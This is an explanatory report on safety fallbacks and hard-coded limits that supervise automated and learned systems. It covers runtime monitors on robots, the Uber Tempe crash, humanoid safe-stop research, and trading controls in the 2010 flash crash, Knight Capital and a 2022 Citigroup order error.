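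Jäger and colleagues measured how much margin a real machine needs beyond the theory. Their wheeled delivery robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path, and the injected fault reversed the steering commands. The fallbacks were two versions of a simple path-following rule. Calculating the recoverable states for one version took about 100 minutes on a laptop, but engineers do this before the robot runs. During operation, the monitor only looks up whether the predicted state is among them. The lookup took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, within a 50-millisecond control cycle.

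In an ideal simulation, looking one cycle ahead was enough to keep the robot within its limit in all 4,000 runs. Jäger and colleagues then ran a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, and finally tested the physical robot on circular paths. The table gives the largest distance from the path in each.

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Ideal simulation | Realistic simulation | Physical robot |
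|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | Not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | Not tested | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | Not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The physical robot stayed within 1 metre in every setup only when the monitor looked 0.75 seconds ahead, 15 times as far as the theory required. At 0.5 seconds it crossed the limit three times, all with a setup that could switch between the two fallbacks. The proof holds for a robot without wheel slip or actuator delay. Jäger and colleagues found the larger margin by trial, so the proof does not cover it. They suggest including slip and delay in future calculations.

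In the final test, a neural network drove the robot around an urban test track, with the monitor's look-ahead set to 0.6 seconds. In three runs the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path, and the fallback controller took over about once per run, for about a second at most. The network could therefore do most of the driving under supervision, but three runs are too few to show how often the supervision would fail.

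### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the impact from the car's data.

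| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | The classification changed repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and the system predicted no conflict with the car's path |
| 1.5 s | The system placed an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | The system recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
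| 0.2 s | An alert sounded, and the system planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The operator began to steer |
| 0 s | The car hit the woman at about 39 mph |

Uber had introduced the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over, but the operator got no alert when the suppression began. Afterwards, the system braked hard only if it could avoid the collision entirely without exceeding its own limits. Otherwise it sounded the alert and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

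The switching rule shows the effect of the suppression. At 45 mph, or about 20 metres a second, a car braking at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared needs about 29 metres to stop. Waiting one second adds 20 metres. The system would have had to recognise the emergency about 49 metres from the woman, or nearly 2.5 seconds before impact, twice as early as it did. A plant can often wait safely to avoid a false trip, but only if the wait fits within the time available.

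Removing the suppression would not have prevented the collision. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started to brake as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would still have hit the woman at more than 30 mph.

The larger failure came earlier, in predicting the woman's path. The system detected her when she was about 107 metres away, which left ample room to stop. But each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions when predicting her path. It also treated unknown objects as stationary, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. A monitor that relied on the same predictions would not have withdrawn authority.

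The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency brake, which might have served as an independent fallback, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo explained that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brake module had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency brake avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

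That left the operator as the main safeguard. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked back at the road about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to make up for her inattention, since drivers take an average of 2.7 seconds to take over.

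Uber later removed the suppression and kept the Volvo systems on. Its engineers changed the radar frequencies and worked with Volvo to decide which braking command should take priority. Uber also changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the classification changed. In Uber's simulation, the new version started to brake more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result is weak evidence of how often the car would have braked falsely at 45 mph.

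Engineers had chosen the suppression and the braking limits as fixed rules, and these rules made the outcome worse, so the crash does not show that learned controllers are too slow for emergencies. It is better evidence for having an emergency brake that does not depend on the main system's perception of the road, and for deciding in advance which brake command takes priority.

### Fallbacks in driverless cars

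A car without an operator has to provide its own fallback. In March 2018, Arizona began requiring companies testing such cars to declare in writing that the cars could reach a "minimal risk condition" if the driving system failed. Arizona defined this as a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop. But the NTSB found that Arizona had no process for verifying these declarations.

By 2026, Zoox and Waymo had described safeguards that also act before the main system fails completely. Zoox's collision checker and Waymo's validation layer both check the main system's proposed paths, much as a Simplex monitor would. Zoox's checker has its own perception system, which could help in a case like Tempe if it does not make the same mistake as the main system.

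Both safeguards contain learned parts, unlike a textbook Simplex monitor. Engineers can prove that a car will stop in time if an obstacle is 30 metres away, but the proof doesn't help if a neural network fails to detect the obstacle. They have to estimate the remaining risk from testing and driving records.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda by Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), addresses this problem for machines that use large general-purpose models. It proposes that these models help interpret the scene but not control the machine directly, and that a Simplex layer supervise the learned controller. Perception software should also report when it cannot identify an object, so that the monitor can respond. Uber's system had a category for unknown objects, but it treated them as stationary and so made a confident prediction about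 objects it had not identified.

Choosing a fallback is also harder on a public road than in a corridor, because a stopped car can obstruct traffic, as some of Waymo's did during the San Francisco blackout. If designers count blocking a junction as unsafe, many states from which the car can stop are no longer recoverable by braking alone. The fallback then has to drive the car to a suitable place, which requires recognising lanes, kerbs and other traffic. Each added task makes the fallback more like the learned system it is supposed to replace, and harder to verify.

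## Stopping a robot before it reaches a person

A robot arm bolted to a factory floor has an easier fallback than a driverless car, because it can usually stop where it is without blocking anyone, but it still has to stop early enough. A Simplex monitor calculates how much room a machine needs to brake for an obstacle. Robot engineers make much the same calculation, except that their obstacle is a person who may be walking towards the robot.

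### Why the safety controller is separate

The software that plans an arm's movements usually has its own safety checks. PickNik's *ros2_control in MoveIt Pro* describes the checks in one commercial product. In every control cycle, its velocity controllers check whether a joint would pass its limit even if it started braking as hard as possible now. They also stop the arm if no new command arrives within 0.2 seconds. But all these checks run in one repeating software loop, so none of them can act if the loop stalls. PickNik therefore warns that the product is not safety-rated. An emergency stop has to be a physical chain of switches that cuts power to the motors without relying on the software.

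Industrial robots have a second, safety-rated controller for this reason. It only compares the robot's measured position and speed with limits set by an engineer, and stops the robot if it exceeds them. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition covers limits on speed and on the space the robot may enter. It adds limits on stopping time and stopping distance, which matter because a faster or more heavily loaded robot takes longer to stop. It also adds a monitored standstill, in which the robot stays powered while the safety controller checks that it doesn't move.

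The reliability that the standard requires of these functions depends on the robot's size, force and speed. Most robots need performance level d or safety integrity level (SIL) 2, both of which allow less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation. Small, slow robots need only performance level b or SIL 1, which allow less than one per 100,000 hours. This lower requirement applies to robots whose arm weighs at most 10 kilograms, exerts at most 50 newtons and moves at no more than 250 millimetres a second.

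A protective stop happens automatically, for example when someone breaks the beams of a light curtain across the entrance to the robot's work area. An emergency stop happens when somebody presses a button. Under machinery standards, the button supplements the automatic stop, since a person may not notice the danger or reach the button in time. The standards also define three categories of stop. In category 0, the power goes off at once. In category 1, the motors brake the machine and then lose power, and in category 2, they brake it and stay powered.

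### The protective separation distance

The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, now largely absorbed into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, defines how close a person may come to a moving robot. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) reproduces the six-term formula for this protective separation distance. The table shows the calculation for a person walking at 1.6 metres a second towards a robot that moves at 1.0 metres a second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly for 0.4 seconds.

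| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.80 m |
| Robot's reaction | How far the robot travels before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| Robot's braking | How far the robot travels while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.20 m |
| Intrusion | How far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | Depends on the sensor |
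| Error in the person's position | How far off the sensor's measurement may be | Depends on the sensor |
| Error in the robot's position | How far off the robot's own measurement may be | Depends on the robot |

The total is 1.1 metres plus the last three allowances. It is the available time expressed as a distance, and Analog Devices explains that robot engineers define it using the process safety time.

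Most of the 1.1 metres comes from the person's movement, which the robot cannot control. The speed of 1.6 metres a second is a convention used when no sensor measures how fast the person is walking. Slowing the robot still shortens the distance considerably, because a slower robot also stops sooner. At half the speed and with equally hard braking, it would stop in 0.2 seconds and the distance would fall to 0.58 metres. A robot can therefore work quickly while people are far away and slow down as they approach, which the standards call speed and separation monitoring.

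For a light curtain, the intrusion allowance in millimetres is 8 × (d − 14), where d is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects 30-millimetre objects adds 128 millimetres, because a hand could pass some way between the beams before the curtain detects it.

The required separation depends heavily on accurate stopping figures. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of skin-like sensors for robots, gives an example in which a robot moving at 5 metres a second needs only 0.236 metres, before the allowances for intrusion and for the person's position. The example assumes that the robot stops in 0.1 seconds and travels 0.05 metres while doing so. If it braked at a constant rate, it would travel 0.25 metres in that time, and the total would be about 0.44 metres.

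### What a learned detector adds

Suppose that engineers put a neural network in the stopping path, and that it needs 0.3 seconds to recognise a person in a camera image. The person and the robot keep approaching each other during that time, so the separation distance grows by

(1.6 + 1.0) × 0.3 = 0.78 metres

to 1.88 metres plus allowances. A light curtain that responds in 11 milliseconds adds about 3 centimetres.

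A delay of 0.3 seconds is realistic. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, tested four networks that locate people for a robot arm. The networks' longest delays between the camera capturing a person and the robot slowing down ranged from 305 milliseconds, for a network that estimates joint positions, to 812 milliseconds, for one that labels each body part. A person walks 0.49 to 1.30 metres in that time. The networks' depth errors would add another 0.15 to 0.40 metres.

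These delays are also not true worst cases. Bricher and Müller measured each network for five minutes, but under the safety-network standard that Analog Devices quotes, the worst case must be worked out by analysis, with measurement used only as a plausibility check. Newer processors should shorten the delays, though, and a factory with spare floor space can keep people further from the robot.

A missed detection is a more serious problem, because no separation distance protects a person the sensor never detects. Bricher and Müller found that one of their methods could not identify a body at all in certain poses. To show with 95% confidence, by testing alone, that a detector fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, engineers would need to run it for about three million hours without such a failure, which is over 340 years on one robot. The result would apply only to conditions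 like those of the test, and retraining the network would put it in doubt.

Learned perception therefore usually stays outside the safety function. The planning software can use it to slow down early or steer around people, while a simple sensor and the safety controller can still stop the robot. If the network misses someone, the robot may still be moving at full speed when the protective stop begins, but the separation distance already allows for this.

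### The case for letting it in

A laser scanner detects that something has entered its field but cannot distinguish a person from a pallet, so the robot slows or stops for both, and needless stops waste time. InternetUA's *Нова система машинного зору відкриває шлях до спільних робочих зон людей і роботів* (2026) reports that stopping and restarting a traditional robot cell after someone enters can take up to ten minutes.

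Bricher and Müller measured how much time better perception might save. Their robot tightened three screws on an engine block while a person worked beside it. With no sensor, it had to move slowly all the time, and the job took 35.1 seconds. A laser scanner reduced this to 27.0 seconds, and the network that labels body parts reduced it to 22.8. That network had the longest delay of the four, but its information about the person's position saved more time than the delay added.

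The experiment was small, with one person, one task and ten repetitions for each method. Bricher and Müller do not present their system as ready for use. They left braking distance out of the calculation because the robot was meant to slow down near a person rather than stop. It slowed to between 50 and 200 millimetres a second, depending on which body part was nearest, so that a collision would stay within the specification's limits on force and pressure.

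The more authority the network has, the more dangerous its mistakes can be. A network that can only add precautions cannot remove any protection. But to keep the robot from stopping for a pallet, the network must be able to withhold a stop. If it then mistakes a crouching worker for a pallet, nothing else stops the robot. This use of the network saves the most time, but it also needs the strongest evidence that it is safe.

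In April 2025, Invanta announced in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) that its camera sensor, which uses AI to detect people near machinery and stop the machine, had received SIL 1 certification. Invanta described it as the first certified camera sensor of its kind. SIL 1 allows ten times as many dangerous failures as SIL 2, the level most industrial robots need.

Other new sensors have reached the higher level. New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* describes an ultrasonic sensor certified to SIL 2 and performance level d. The American company Sensory Robotics obtained performance level d for SR-1, which uses three-dimensional machine vision to draw moving safety zones around a robot. These certificates show that a sensor that views the whole space can replace a fence or a flat light curtain, but they do not establish that a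 learned detector can meet the same requirement.

*PROTECT*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, presents a prototype camera system that distinguishes people from other objects. *Person and Object Detection* describes a related design that combines several kinds of detector with depth and motion analysis and a check for images unlike the training data. This redundancy helps only if no single condition, such as poor light, makes all the detectors fail at once. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) sets out the development steps that a safety case would need and acknowledges that technical and legal obstacles still keep AI out of safety-critical use.

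Another approach keeps the decision hard-coded but supplies it with better measurements. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes monitors that calculate everywhere the person and the robot could be in the next moments and intervene only if those regions overlap. A robot can then keep working with a person about 0.2 metres away. Engineers can verify the calculation, but it still relies on perception to measure the person's position continuously and correctly.

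### Why a walking robot cannot simply lose power

A humanoid that loses power in mid-step falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. It is therefore an exception to the assumption, made so far, that a robot without power is harmless. Unlike a stopped arm, a humanoid needs energy and computation to stay safe, a difference that *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls the fail-passive gap.

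Ding and colleagues at Siemens tried to build a conventional safety system around a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid. The robot moved small cubes in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres with a light curtain across the open side. When someone crossed the curtain, a safety controller sent a stop command by radio, and the robot's own balance controller brought it to a standstill.

| Stage | Time |
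|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms |
| Safety controller reads the signal and decides | 19–50 ms |
| Radio message reaches the robot | 30–39 ms, with a limit of 192 ms |
| Robot's computer processes the message | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds. The stages add up to that figure with the usual radio delay, but to 1.27 seconds with the full 192-millisecond delay. In that time a person could walk 2 metres across a work area only 3 metres long, and the robot might be walking towards them.

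The last stage takes most of the time, and engineers cannot shorten it just by braking harder. Stopping too abruptly can tip the robot over, and if the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put that foot down before it can stand still. The separation distance must therefore allow for a command that arrives at the point in the step from which stopping takes longest.

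The balance controller is also the stage with no established failure rate. Ding and colleagues use a conventional Siemens emergency stop for comparison, in which two switches called contactors cut the power and the whole chain fails dangerously about 7 times in a billion hours. In the humanoid, the balance controller replaces the contactors. Ding and colleagues interrupted the radio link 12 times, and the robot reached a stable standstill within 1.3 seconds every time. That is encouraging, but 12 tests are too few to establish a failure rate.

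A fixed rule can decide that the robot must stop before it reaches a person, but the balance controller, which is often a neural network, has to carry out the stop and remain in control afterwards. A short deadline therefore does not move authority to a hard-coded mechanism in this case.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a network to predict whether a G1 humanoid could stop safely from its current state. The states from which it can do so form a "safe-stoppable envelope", which corresponds to the recoverable region in the Simplex architecture. No one can calculate this envelope exactly for a machine with so many joints, so Sun and colleagues replayed recorded states in a simulator, triggered the stop from each, and trained the network on the results. The network can then trigger a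 stop before the robot leaves the envelope.

On five new runs of the physical robot, the network recognised 94.1% of the states from which a stop would fail, but it also raised false alarms in 30.0% of the states from which a stop would succeed. Most failures in this task happened when the upper body hit something while the legs stood still, so the results provide little evidence about falls in mid-stride. In simulation, the network's accuracy on dangerous states fell from 88.8% to 74.7% when the floor had more grip than in training.

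Sun and colleagues' suggestion that the monitor can satisfy SIL 2 doesn't hold up. They base it on the monitor recognising over 99% of dangerous states with a stricter threshold. But SIL 2's limit of 1 failure in 100 demands applies only to safety functions that act less than once a year, and functions that act more often must meet a limit on failures per hour. The 99% figure also comes from simulation, and at that threshold the monitor rejected 38% of the safe states. Three of the monitor's developers later worked on the Siemens study, which concludes that such a monitor gives a probability rather than a certifiable guarantee.

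A later system learns the stop as well as the prediction. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained one network to bring a G1 to a standstill and two more to judge whether the robot could still stop. One of these estimates the probability of success from the outcomes of earlier stops, and the other uses the robot's height, tilt and speed to estimate the danger. The robot tries to stop only if both estimates have been favourable for several control cycles in a row. Otherwise its joints switch to damping, resisting movement so that the robot falls less violently.

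In simulation, the stopping network succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 attempts that started from human movements not used in its training. It reached its limit at speeds of around 2 to 3 metres a second. The two checks approved 3.89% of the stops that would fail, and 99.78% of the stops they approved succeeded.

If both percentages describe the same attempts, the checks also rejected about a third of the stops that would have succeeded, and the robot would have fallen on purpose when it could have stayed upright. About 6,400 attempts failed, so the checks wrongly approved roughly 250. If those 250 were 0.22% of all approvals, the checks approved about 113,000 stops, although some 173,000 would have succeeded. A false alarm on an ordinary arm interrupts production, whereas a false alarm from this check makes a humanoid fall, which is what the system is meant to prevent.

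Neither system measures the distance to a nearby person when it chooses between standing and falling. Ding and colleagues recommend limiting the robot to walking speeds its balance controller can recover from, and using physical protection against falls. Until someone can show how reliably a humanoid stops, keeping people out of its reach is better supported than relying on any of these predictions.

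### Standards for robots that balance

Existing standards were not written for such machines. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial sites. A study group of the engineering association IEEE (2025) also found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when standing still.

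The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation. Novanta, which takes part in the drafting, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests completion in mid-2028. A second part will deal with how companies install the robots. Neither part will apply to homes, where Figure has been testing its humanoids, although ISO is also drafting requirements common to industrial and service robots.

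Manufacturers are building humanoid robots before the standards for them are finished. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that Chinese companies had developed more than 400 humanoid models by July 2026, and that the government wanted to be able to deploy them at a scale of 10,000 by the end of the year. The government's draft plan for at least 100 standards runs to 2028.

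Europe's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarises a guide that examined five planned ISO documents on humanoid and legged robots and found that none had been published. On the current timetable, a company that sells a humanoid to a European factory in early 2027 will have to comply with the regulation more than a year before it can use ISO 25785-1 to help show that the robot can stop safely.

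## Order limits and trading halts in fast markets

A robot's protective stop covers one machine and the people near it, but in a stock market thousands of programs trade with one another, and a faulty one can send millions of orders before anybody understands what has gone wrong. Firms and exchanges use two hard-coded mechanisms to guard against this. A pre-trade limit checks a firm's orders before they reach the market and blocks any that fail, such as one that is far too large. A trading halt stops all trading in a share, or in the whole market, after a sharp price move.

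A pre-trade limit meets a short deadline by acting in the instant before an order leaves the firm. A trading halt extends the deadline so that people and slower programs can work out what a share is worth before the price moves again.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices, already down more than 4% on the day, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. Staff of two American regulators, the SEC for shares and the CFTC for futures, investigated together and published their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

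The staff traced the fall to one large sale in a nervous market. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a future whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company left the sale to an algorithm with a simple target:

contracts to sell = 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute

The algorithm sold without regard to price or time. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size by the same company, which people had partly managed by hand, took more than five hours.

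The rule treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. But much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly. They soon resold the contracts they bought, often to each other. In the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13 p.m., these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under the 9% rule, those trades alone would have led the algorithm to sell another 2,430 contracts, about 12 times the firms' net purchases.

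*The Flash Crash*, a presentation of research on the individual trades, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the previous three days. This is compatible with the regulators' account, because programs that behaved normally could still speed up selling under a badly chosen rule.

### What ended the fall

At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic mechanism at CME, the exchange where the E-Mini trades, stopped trading in the contract for five seconds because the next trades would have taken the price outside a set range. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. CME Group (2010) argues that the pause led to the recovery by giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. In testimony about the crash, CME Group put the rise at 40 points in three minutes, or nearly 4%.

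CME has an interest in that explanation, but the timing supports it, since the price began to recover within seconds of the pause. The large seller's algorithm also kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., so the recovery did not depend on it stopping.

Still, the regulators had only one crash to study. *The Flash Crash* attributes the recovery to "fundamental buyers", who buy to hold a position rather than to resell it within minutes. They may have bought because the price had become so low, because the pause gave them time to place orders, or both. Trading records can show when they bought, but not what they would have done without the pause.

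Five seconds is also very little time for a person. Drivers need an average of 2.7 seconds to start taking over a car, and a trader would also have had to judge whether the price made sense. According to the joint report, pausing also lets algorithms reset their parameters. If this was the main effect, the halt worked by interrupting a loop between programs, which can take less time than a person needs to make a decision.

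The pause covered only the E-Mini. As share prices fell, many firms' trading programs switched off automatically, as designed, so that staff could assess the situation before trading again. With so many buyers gone, some sell orders could be matched only with stub quotes, which firms post at absurd prices to meet their obligation to quote. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny or less. Stopping is a safe state for a single firm, but when many firms stopped at once, the remaining sellers had almost no buyers.

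### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A pre-trade limit might have prevented the losses on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in American listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened that day. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight was installing new code on the router's eight servers for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was about to start. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician missed one server and nobody checked the work, so on that server the flag still switched on Power Peg.

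Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. The old function could then keep sending orders after the customer's order had been filled. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to the router.

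From 8:01 a.m., well before any harm occurred, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. A chemical plant can count an operator as a safeguard if the operator has 10 minutes to respond. Knight's staff had almost 90 minutes, so the speed of trading had little to do with the failure at this stage.

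After the opening, Knight had much less time to respond. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Senior staff at Knight noticed a large position building up in one account when the market opened. The firm's main risk monitor displayed only completed trades, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. It sent no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so the person watching had to know them. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit would have acted within about a second.

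### The repair that made it worse

Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so new orders now activated it there too. The SEC does not estimate how much this added to the loss.

Going back to the old version was an understandable mistake, since the problem appeared just after the staff installed new code. But the router kept sending orders while they looked for the cause. Disconnecting it would have stopped the damage even without a diagnosis, but Knight had no procedure that told staff when to do so. Nuclear plants use symptom-based procedures so that operators can act before they know the cause.

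### Where a pre-trade limit has to sit

The SEC had already adopted a rule to prevent this kind of accident in November 2010. Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls that block orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits, both for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The controls must also block orders whose price or size looks wrong, or that appear to duplicate earlier ones. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

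Knight had several such controls, but they checked orders before the router, where the fault occurred. One limited an order's price to within 9.5% of the best price in the market. It did not apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the opening, and it would not have caught a large number of orders at ordinary prices. The SEC found that Knight needed a check between the router and the market, such as one comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. An independent protection layer in a process plant has to meet the same requirement, because a safeguard cannot correct a fault that occurs after it has acted.

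Knight had also reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that it complied with the rule. The reviewers listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

A halt based on share prices would have been a poor substitute for a limit on Knight's trading. Knight traded in 154 stocks. In 37 of them, its trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. In many of the others, Knight could build up a large position without moving the price enough to attract attention. Share prices can be used to detect trouble in a market, but a firm's order count and capital are better measures of trouble at the firm itself. Spending and rate limits for software agents rely on similar measures.

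### Warnings and blocks at Citigroup

Ten years later, some controls at Citigroup in London did stop orders before they reached the market. *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes an error on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. A trader who wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares, a group of shares traded together, typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

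The order system had two kinds of control. A trader could dismiss a soft block, but not a hard one.

| Control | Limit | Could the trader override it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the whole basket | $100 million | Yes | The trader overrode it |
| Value of one share order | $50 million | Yes | The trader overrode it |
| Order as a share of average daily volume | 30% | Yes | The trader overrode it |
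| Value of one share order | $2 billion | No | Together with the next block, stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Number of shares in one order | 200 million | No | Together with the previous block, stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |

At 8:56 a.m., one pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every soft block with a single click. Like the alarms at the Milford Haven refinery, the warnings were too numerous to be much use.

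Missing market data made the error harder to notice. The warning that should have shown the basket's total value instead showed that the value could not be found. The trader also checked a field that normally multiplied the number of units by the index price. Without a price, the system used minus 1, so the field showed minus 58 million, which the trader mistook for the intended value. A last pop-up showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, but the trader clicked "OK".

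The trading system rejected another seven orders and began to execute the remaining 284, worth $189 billion, but the trader had chosen an algorithm that spread the sale over the day. Other automatic controls suspended 242 of the orders. By the time the trader cancelled the rest at 9:10:30, the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of the $189 billion. A broad index of European shares outside Britain fell about 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

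The slow schedule gave the trader time to find the mistake. At 9:07, another screen showed a large and growing position in the wrong direction, and cancelling took three and a half minutes and several attempts. The teams monitoring trading were slower. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on the 284 alerts about large orders. A second team, whose system had filtered out all but eight of the alerts, emailed that desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

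The FCA concluded that a hard block on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. That was nearly 70 times the sale the trader intended, but less than 1% of the one the trader entered. A hard block can therefore be loose enough to cause few false trips and still catch an enormous mistake, but it is less useful against smaller ones. A basket ten times too large, at $580 million, would have passed the New York limit, and the bank would have depended on the warnings.

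Within two weeks, Citigroup added the $4 billion block in Europe and cut the limit for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million. It also tightened a control that suspends an order when the share price moves by more than a set percentage. The bank had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% at the start of the pandemic and never reviewed it. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority fined it another £33.9 million, partly for breaking the regulator's rule on algorithmic trading (*Final Notice*, 2024).

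### American price bands and market-wide halts

Pre-trade limits cannot prevent a crash in which each firm's orders are reasonable on their own. To guard against such crashes, American exchanges use price bands on individual shares and halts for the whole market. They began testing halts for single shares in June 2010, a month after the flash crash. Price bands began replacing those single-share halts in 2013, and the SEC made the bands permanent in 2019.

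The Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan sets price bands around a reference price, the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The width of the bands depends on the type of share and its previous closing price.

| Previous closing price | Shares in the S&P 500 or Russell 1000, and selected funds | Other shares and funds |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
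| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

Trades must stay within price bands set around a share's reference price. For a large company's share with a reference price of $25, trades must normally stay between $23.75 and $26.25. In the last 25 minutes of the day, the bands double in width for large companies' shares and for other shares priced at $3 or less.

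A share enters a "limit state" when the best offer to sell falls to the lower band or the best offer to buy rises to the upper one. Trading continues, and traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel all the orders at that price. If they don't, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes, which gives people time to investigate, and may extend the pause by another five. The 15-second wait filters out brief gaps that other programs can fill, much as a timer in a process plant prevents some false trips.

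The bands limit how fast a price can fall more than how far, because the reference price moves too. Suppose a share drops steadily by 1% a minute and trades are evenly spaced. The average price over the last five minutes is only about 2.5% above the current price. Even with the short delay in updating the reference price, the share could lose about a quarter of its value in half an hour without reaching a 5% band.

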